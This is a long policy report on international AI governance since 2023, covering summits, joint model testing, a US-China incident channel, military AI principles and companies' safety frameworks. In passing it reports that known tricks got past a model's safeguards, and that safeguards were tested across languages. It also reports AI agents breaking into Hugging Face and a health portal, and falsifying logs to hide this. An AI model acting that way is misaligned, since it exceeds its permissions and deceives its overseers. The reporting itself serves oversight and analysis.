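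It is also too early to tell whether Cuéllar's argument is right. If discussing benefits makes it easier to discuss risk later, the countries that joined in New Delhi should eventually take part in a serious discussion of risk, but their first declaration shows no sign of one. Cuéllar himself thinks governments still take the loss of human control too lightly. He notes that they have no framework to ensure that developers test, before release, every model that could help someone build a weapon.

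### Does hosting pay?

After the Paris summit, DFRLab asked why countries were so eager to host AI summits and compared them to the Olympic Games, which are also expensive for the host. There is little evidence that hosting an AI summit brings investment or lasting prestige, and most of it comes from announcements made at the events.

The large investment totals announced at the Paris and New Delhi summits do not measure what the summits achieved. A company that has already decided to build a data centre may wait a few weeks to announce it at the summit. Cheap electricity or a large market might have attracted the same money without a summit. A fairer test would compare AI investment in France before and after February 2025 with investment in a similar country that did not host, such as Germany. Even then, one pair of countries would prove little, because energy prices, taxes and the plans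 of a few large firms could easily hide the summit's effect.

Gains in reputation are no easier to measure. Attendance is a poor guide because Brookings alone has published two figures for New Delhi, one double the other. Britain has the best claim to have gained, since other governments copied its safety institute. But it could not keep the summits focused on safety, and eTrade for all describes the Paris meeting as a setback to Britain's ambition to be the global hub for AI safety.

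India had a diplomatic success when it joined the American-led Pax Silica during its summit. Fortune described this as a sign of much warmer relations with the United States after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. The summit was a convenient occasion to sign the agreement, but the two governments could have signed it at another time.

Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have both agreed to host summits, so governments evidently expect some benefit. Switzerland's summit budget is so small that one additional research centre or corporate headquarters might repay it, yet that gain could be far too small to detect in national investment figures.

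## What do rival governments share while they compete?

A government can publish some of what it knows about AI safety without giving a rival an advantage. Suppose British testers find a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves better when it detects a test. Chinese developers could use the method on their own models, which would also make Britain safer, because a failure in a Chinese system could reach British networks. Governments can share warnings for similar reasons. If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) start breaking into websites, either country can warn the other without losing anything, and both can act on the information.

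Other safety knowledge is riskier to share. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the flaw. A rival can use detailed scores on a test of hacking skill to see how far ahead the model is. Access to the model is riskier still, because a rival can train its own system on its answers. Some knowledge also has military uses, since a test built to detect dangerous hacking skill can help an army develop more of it.

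If governments think this way, what they share should depend on how much they must reveal and whether the other side reveals as much in return. Their record since 2023 only partly fits this expectation.

### A scientific review that gives away no secrets

The International AI Safety Report requires the least from the governments that support it. It reviews published research on general-purpose AI, so no country has to hand over test results or give anyone access to a model.

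Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads the independent experts who write it and have the final say on its content. Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the first full edition, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a representative, who could comment on drafts but had no veto. The 30 countries included the United States and China. Britain's AI institute provides the secretariat. A government that backs the report therefore supports the process without accepting every sentence, so it commits itself to little.

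An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, to which 96 experts contributed, followed on 29 January 2025, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Because the research moves too fast for a yearly report, the team also published a shorter update in October 2025 on models that reason step by step and how hard they are to monitor.

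The 2025 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as dependence on a few suppliers. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The UN Panel later raised the same dilemma. The 2025 edition does not recommend which mistake governments should prefer, which makes it easier for countries with opposite policies to support it.

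Even so, the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not back the final version. China, Britain and the EU backed it. The United States had no secrets to protect, since the report used public sources and was itself public. The administration does not seem to have explained its decision, but the refusal came in the same month as Kratsios's speech in New Delhi. The report still went ahead, with contributions from American researchers, because this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on any one government.

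### Joint tests among friendly institutes

The AI safety institutes have gone further and tested models together. The network that governments promised in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All except Kenya had endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, from which the organisers had excluded China.

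China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The match is not exact, because the association links existing universities and research centres and is not a single government laboratory, but the network could have invited it.

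The members have run three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | What they tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, made by Meta | General knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages | Small differences in method changed the results |
| February 2025, led by Singapore | Two models that anyone can download | Safeguards in ten languages, against requests involving crime, private data and copyright, and attempts to bypass them | Both the safeguards and the automatic grading varied by language |
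| Mid-2025, led by Singapore and Britain | A mix of downloadable and closed models | Agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyber attacks | Testers need better methods before they can rely on agents' scores |

In the exercise on languages, a group of countries did work that one institute could not do alone. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages that included Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Mandarin. They ran the prompts on the same two models, then used another AI model to grade the answers and had people check the grading. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and an English-speaking tester might never notice. The teams also found that literal translation was not enough, because a prompt about fraud, for example, has to describe a kind of fraud that local people would recognise.

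The institutes shared the part of safety knowledge that is easiest to share. They tested models that anyone can download, which kept the political risk low because nobody needs permission to test such models and the results reveal little that a rival could not find out alone. For the exercise on agents, they used public tests and said they cared more about improving the methods than about measuring what the models could do.

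Britain and the United States shared more with each other. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its biological and cyber abilities, before its release. They found that known tricks could get past its built-in safeguards in most cases. They published a summary, but the full results would have been far more useful to an attacker. Two close allies could do this with the companies' consent, but there is no sign that the whole network has done the same.

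The United States has also become less visible in the joint exercises. It helped lead the one in 2024 but is missing from the published lists of participants in the next two. In September 2025, the American institute published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, and reported that they trailed American ones in performance and security. Such a warning can help users everywhere, including in China, but this one also served as advertising for American products.

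In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety" and "institutes". The change probably reflects the same politics that had already led Britain and the United States to drop "safety" from the names of their own bodies. The new name also describes the work accurately, because the members had been comparing methods of measurement all along. Governments that disagree about which dangers matter can still agree that a test should give the same result wherever it is run.

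China can read what the network publishes, so it has lost little knowledge by being excluded. The members may have lost more, because people around the world download Chinese models and the institutes have no regular way to compare their findings with those of Chinese testers or to ask how a model's developers tested it.

### The American-Chinese dialogue and a channel for incidents

A direct channel between Washington and Beijing would carry more sensitive information. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a way to alert each other to incidents.

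The United States and China apparently could not agree on a name for their AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Both names refer to the same technology, so the difference has no practical effect yet, but it suggests that agreeing on the meaning of "incident" will take some work.

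The Chinese government also gave the talks a more limited role. On 28 September, its foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI but that the UN should be central to governing it, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). China can therefore talk privately with Washington without giving up its case for equal membership elsewhere.

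The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Four days earlier, China's commerce ministry had said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under their mechanism for trade consultations (Securities Times, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Biden's officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the new talks. It helps that both men have direct access to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the safety talks, and finance officials would not be the ones investigating a runaway AI agent.

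The governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted it was unclear which incidents would lead to its use and what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

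VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, interviewed specialists about this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. This had already happened elsewhere. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the trigger to be more serious, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

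Triolo also pointed out that each government must learn of an incident before it can warn the other. Both would need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the news on. If Washington relies on voluntary reports, the channel will carry only what companies choose to disclose. Triolo suggested that technical staff at the existing safety institutions could run the channel.

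In a speech on 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing practices are a sensible place to start because they are among the safest things to share. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, likewise proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

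Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the APEC summit. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that both leaders saw at least minimal safeguards as a good thing. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

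The leaders' conversation was separate from the promised round of the dialogue. The two governments had scheduled that round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. A caption in Abiri's article of 24 November still listed it as upcoming. It is unconfirmed whether officials met on 27 November, and neither a result from the round nor a definition of an incident is on the public record.

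### Military AI

Governments are most guarded about AI in their armed forces. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are a separate series that began nine months before Bletchley. The Netherlands hosted the first, and Kenya will host the next in April 2027. Each summit so far has produced a text that is not legally binding.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
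|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to action | Blueprint for action | 20 principles |
| Countries endorsing | About 60 | About 60 | 35 of the 85 attending |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The texts became more specific as support fell. In The Hague, governments mostly agreed that military AI needed responsible use and more discussion. By 2026 the principles covered human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Under the principles, countries should also share information about how they oversee such systems, but only where national security allows, an exception that a government could use to share nothing.

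The greater detail cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States had accepted the 2024 text and had promoted its own declaration on military AI since 2023. Delegates in A Coruña also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants responsible limits but fears accepting them if its adversaries do not. Russia, whose army uses AI in Ukraine, had not been invited to the first summit, so the countries that endorsed the principles could not count on it to make the same promise.

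Nine months after both countries declined to endorse that text, Trump and Xi seem to have agreed on one of its central ideas. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

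The terms of the agreement are unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account says Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Bessent described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably satisfy the second.

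Neither government has said what involvement means. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covered a single, rare decision, although outsiders could not verify it either.

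### Sensitivity explains how much they share, but not who takes part

In all four cases, governments share less detail as the subject becomes more sensitive. They support a review of public research and test downloadable models with friendly governments. They promise a rival a channel with no published rules, and they endorse military principles that let them withhold any information they choose.

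But sensitivity is a poor guide to which governments take part. The United States would not back the scientific report, the least sensitive of the four, yet it agreed with China on a channel for incidents and then, if Bessent is right, on military decisions. This must be partly because the Trump administration dislikes international bodies and documents about risk, and prefers to deal directly with one powerful counterpart. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). An agreement between two presidents fits that view much better than a text endorsed by 35 or 90 governments.

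Reciprocity matters for the same reason. Countries can benefit from a scientific report without giving anything back, so one country's refusal changes little. But a channel for reporting incidents is useless unless both sides use it, and a limit on autonomous weapons may be dangerous for a country whose enemy ignores it. Governments also have the most to gain from a rival's cooperation in these two areas.

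### Is cooperation between rivals hollow?

Sceptics have plenty of evidence from November alone. Three days before the presidents met, the US Department of Commerce restricted China's ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview where he also said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said of the contest, "Whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has good reason to keep quiet about its own failures and to suspect that a request for information is spying.

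The same incentive applies to armies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. Requiring a human to approve each step slows the system down, so a side that secretly drops this requirement may gain an advantage that the other cannot detect until a war starts. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

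The opposing argument is that rivals need warnings more than friends do. If an American agent broke into a British hospital's network, officials in London would probably assume an accident and call Washington. If it broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might assume an attack and retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote of the OpenAI incidents that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Bessent likewise said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". On this view, competition is the reason for the channel, so continued competition does not discredit it. Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

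A harder problem is that the side receiving a warning might not believe it. A government that had launched a cyber attack on purpose could use the channel to call it an accident. A government reporting a real accident could hand over the agent's records as evidence, but these might reveal how the system works and where it is weak. The records may also be unreliable, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their actions. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

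An early warning avoids part of this problem. If American officials tell Beijing about an escaped agent before Chinese engineers find it, their claim of an accident is easier to believe, because an attacker would want to keep the agent secret. They could also say which addresses the agent is using and how to block it without explaining how it was trained. But this works only if the company tells its government within hours and someone in Beijing answers, so Triolo's point about domestic reporting matters more than another statement by the two presidents.

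The case for warning a rival is therefore stronger than the sceptics think, but it gives neither country a reason to share its best models, full test results or chips. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for now was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The sceptics' objection applies more to the military agreement, because each side would have to trust the other's restraint in secret systems. A channel for incidents requires less trust, and officials could start with a written definition of an incident, a staffed office in each capital and a practice alert.

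## Did companies keep the promises they made in Seoul?

Governments can warn each other about a dangerous model only if its developer has looked for the danger and told someone. In May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would do both. Their Frontier AI Safety Commitments are not legally binding, but they are more specific than the governments' own declarations and include a deadline.

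Each company agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company policy that says which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company will do if it finds them. The full text, copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs:

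| Paragraph | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, to explain how it chose them, and to check whether a model has crossed them |
| III | To explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
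| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy" the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risks below it |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| VI | To follow paragraphs I to V, and to assign staff and resources to the work |
| VII | To publish how it is carrying out its promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit |
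| VIII | To explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing its models, its framework and whether it follows the framework |

Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". Two companies could therefore keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk. But according to a footnote, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies may also change their approach if they publish the changes and their reasons.

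### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Three days before the Paris summit, the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original 16, as MLex (2025) reported.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, checked whether each of the original 16 companies had met every part of the promise by the deadline. Six had kept the promise fully, four partly, and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project's press release (2025) named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had missed at least one part.

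METR, an American research group that tests AI models, checks only whether each company has published a safety framework. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have and six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. It puts IBM and Samsung in between. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts both as having broken their promise, which brings its total to eight of the 20 companies.

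The number of companies with a framework has not changed since the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found twelve companies with one in September 2026. Ten of the original 16 signatories have published a framework, which matches the ten that The Midas Project judged to have met the promise fully or partly. The companies that missed the deadline apparently still have not published one.

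Seven of the eight get the grade "not kept" because the deadline has passed and the document does not exist. Samsung could argue for "partly kept". Some of these companies might reply that the commitments cover only frontier models and that they don't build any. That would excuse them from testing such models, but they had still promised a document by the deadline.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the Seoul summit, as Ritchie and colleagues note, so the promise cannot explain those three. The deadline probably influenced the other companies. A later update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. METR had counted all twelve by March, so at least seven must have appeared within about three months, around the time of the Paris summit.

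### What the frameworks contain

Six of the twelve published frameworks lacked something that paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments call for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a model's release in nine, and conditions for halting its development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. Cohere's had none and dealt mainly with problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

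The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve texts on 65 criteria, including how a company looks for unknown risks and who can overrule its executives. They gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

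These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul text. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so the standard is not completely out of reach. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

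One of their findings bears directly on the Seoul promises. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model has exceeded a limit defined that way.

### xAI, from the promise to the product

Elon Musk's company xAI shows how much publishing a framework, writing a good one and following it can differ. It published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and the final version in August, so its promise to publish is rated "partly kept".

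The framework scored 16%. xAI and Meta were the only companies to describe concrete ways in which their models could cause a disaster, but xAI scored 5% for its safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out. METR still credits xAI with thresholds, but the passage it quotes outlines thresholds the company "may utilize", which is a weak commitment.

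In July 2025, between the two versions, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. It had committed in its framework to share such results. The card followed about six weeks later, on 20 August, with results on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI published the final framework, without those thresholds, the next month. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them. The company could also argue that the draft wasn't binding, though it had promised a finished framework by February.

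xAI did share its results for Grok 4, but only after people were already using the model, so it partly kept that promise. It broke the Seoul promise to explain changes, since Zhu found no public account of any of its four revisions. Whether it kept Grok 4's risks at a tolerable level cannot be judged from the company's own report alone.

Other companies have followed their frameworks even when doing so was a burden. Anthropic introduced stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the framework's thresholds. The evidence for this is Anthropic's own account, but a company that wanted to avoid that burden could have decided that the uncertainty did not require stronger protections.

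### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened the framework that SaferAI had ranked first. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

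Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems. A careful company that stops alone loses money and influence while less careful ones carry on, and the public may be no safer. METR's policy director feared that, without clear lines, companies would accept a little more risk each time, a "frog-boiling effect".

Paragraph IV of the Seoul text makes no exception for competition. Anthropic's best defence is the clause that lets companies change their approach if they explain why. It refers to all eight paragraphs, so a company could claim that it covers even the promise to stop. But a promise not to build an intolerably dangerous model means little if the company can withdraw it by giving a reason. The more natural reading is that a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but must still stop if it cannot. On that reading, Anthropic has not kept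 the part of paragraph IV about development. This does not mean that it has built a model it considered intolerable, and there is no public evidence that it has.

Anthropic gave up a pledge that four other companies had never put in writing. METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI.

Competitors that signed the Seoul commitments promised to stop under the same conditions as Anthropic, but this gave Anthropic little reassurance. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, and nobody checks whether the signatories would stop. Anthropic's worry that competitors would continue without it is therefore reasonable, but every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

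Anthropic gave its reasons, as the Seoul text requires, but not a full account of what it had changed. Of the 86 material changes Zhu counted in version 3.0, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 added a new one. The company explained at length why it was loosening its promises but never mentioned dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

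Other companies revise their frameworks in a similar way. Across seven companies, Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. When new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to just under half. In their own accounts, the companies did not identify 30% of all changes and described another 34% only in general terms. They were more open about strengthening a promise than about weakening it. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic's Claude models helped to classify the changes, and only Zhu checked the classifications independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

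### Earlier promises to the White House and the G7

Leading AI companies had made similar promises in 2023, when the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from them on subjects such as testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated content. The companies in Seoul agreed to follow "current best practices" on the same eight subjects. Ten companies accepted both sets of promises, so their record on the 2023 commitments partly shows whether they kept the Seoul ones.

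*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%.

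Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with an average of 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, and five of them also made the Seoul commitments: Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Nvidia.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof that the company protects its models. The company may still protect them and have good reason not to describe its defences. Some of the 16 companies barely develop their own models. Most of these zeros therefore belong under "cannot be judged". The White House had not asked for progress reports, so nobody can say how much the promises changed what the companies did.

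The G7 tried to fill that gap. Its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, agreed in October 2023, is also voluntary, but since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire on how they follow it. This makes their claims easier to compare. However, the OECD does not audit the answers, so they do not prove that a company follows the code.

### Does home country predict compliance?

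American companies have published more often than others:

| Headquarters | Published a framework | Published none for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
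| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

Nine of the 11 American companies have a framework, compared with three of the nine others. But most of the companies at the frontier are American, and frontier companies had the most reason to write one. Hosting a summit made little difference. Samsung and Mistral both come from host countries and fell short, and Mistral missed a deadline set for the summit in Paris, where it is based.

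A company's home country predicts little beyond whether it published a safety framework. In SaferAI's assessment, the nine American frameworks scored between 11% and 34%, and the framework from G42, an Emirati company, scored higher than seven of them. Nearly all the companies in the White House study were American, yet their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Being a leading developer therefore seems to matter more than being American, although all six companies are also American.

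The three Chinese companies have no record of keeping their Seoul promises, but two of them also signed a Chinese pledge. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Zhipu and 01.AI among its first signatories. Seventeen companies signed it in December 2024, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Carnegie Endowment found it very similar to the Seoul commitments, with promises to search for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. Chinese developers may care more about a promise made at home, under a state-backed body, than about one made to Britain and South Korea.

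That would not make them more transparent. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results, so it may be more careful than its public record suggests.

### From promise to law

Several governments have since made parts of these promises compulsory:

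| Law | In force | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models. Those that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to comply must write a safety framework with measurable risk levels |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of very large models throughout their life, and report to the government |
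| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Meet nearly the same duties as in California, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The duty to follow a published framework is the biggest change. In Seoul a company could promise this at no legal risk, but California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues think it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is hard to break, so the law may also encourage companies to promise less.

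Supporters of voluntary pledges can call this sequence a success. A few companies invented safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments spread them, and legislators then had working examples to copy. Zhang and colleagues say the frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. Yoshua Bengio said in 2024 that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul pledge, and to some extent it has.

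The pledges deserve only part of the credit. EU governments had settled the main terms of the AI Act before the Seoul summit, so the pledges could influence the Code of Practice but not the decision to regulate. Pledges can also delay laws if they convince the public that companies already have the problem under control. The Midas Project warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits" of promises they do not keep.

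Legislators have copied the promises to write, publish and explain safety frameworks more readily than the promise to stop work on a model that is too risky. Signatories of the EU code agree to continue with a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. California requires companies to follow their own frameworks but lets them decide whether those frameworks cover pausing. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the Californian law, which closely follows the law's wording. Its pledge to pause was in its voluntary policy, so California probably could not have enforced it.

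## Did governments deliver what they announced?

California can now fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, but governments face no such penalty for breaking a summit promise. Velasco and colleagues argued before the Paris summit that regular meetings keep the participants accountable. After that summit, however, some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for the summits to end because they had achieved so little.

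The 16 promises below cover all four summits. Three are promises of private investment that a host government announced as its own success.

| Summit | Promise | Who was responsible | Deadline or budget | By late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | A national institute to test advanced models | Britain | Grew out of a £100 million taskforce | Still testing, as the AI Security Institute | Kept |
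| Bletchley | An international scientific report on AI safety | Britain, with Yoshua Bengio as chair | No fixed budget announced | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 | Kept |
| Bletchley | Government testing of new models before release | Ten countries and the EU | None | Britain and the United States have tested some models; most of the others have not shown that they do | Partly kept |
| Bletchley | A "mini virtual Summit" within six months | Britain and South Korea | Early May 2024 | Took place on 21–22 May 2024 | Partly kept |
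| Bletchley | "to sustain an inclusive global dialogue" | All endorsers | None | Governments still meet | Cannot be judged |
| Seoul | A network of safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU | None | Three joint testing exercises | Kept |
| Seoul | To "identify thresholds" for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | Proposals before the Paris summit | No shared thresholds in the Paris or New Delhi texts | Not kept |
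| Paris | To take stock of companies' safety commitments | France | At the summit | No company presented its framework at the event | Not kept |
| Paris | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI | France and eight other founding members | €400 million to start | The foundation Current AI exists; its launch does not prove the spending | Partly kept |
| Paris | A coalition for environmentally sustainable AI | France and two UN bodies | None | Nearly 140 partners by May 2025 | Kept |
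| Paris | Support for a UN panel and dialogue on AI | All endorsers | None | The Panel reported and the Dialogue met in July 2026 | Kept |
| Paris | €109 billion of private investment in France | Investors; France announced it | "Over the coming years" | Some permits and contracts | Cannot be judged |
| Paris | A €10 billion AI supercomputer | The company Fluidstack, by agreement with France | In operation in 2026 | Fluidstack withdrew | Not kept |
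| New Delhi | A Global AI Impact Commons | India | None | Opened with over 80 examples from more than 30 countries | Kept |
| New Delhi | A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 22 countries and institutions | None | Contains no duty that anyone could measure | Cannot be judged |
| New Delhi | Over $200 billion of investment in India | Investors; India announced it | February 2028 | Not yet due | Cannot be judged |

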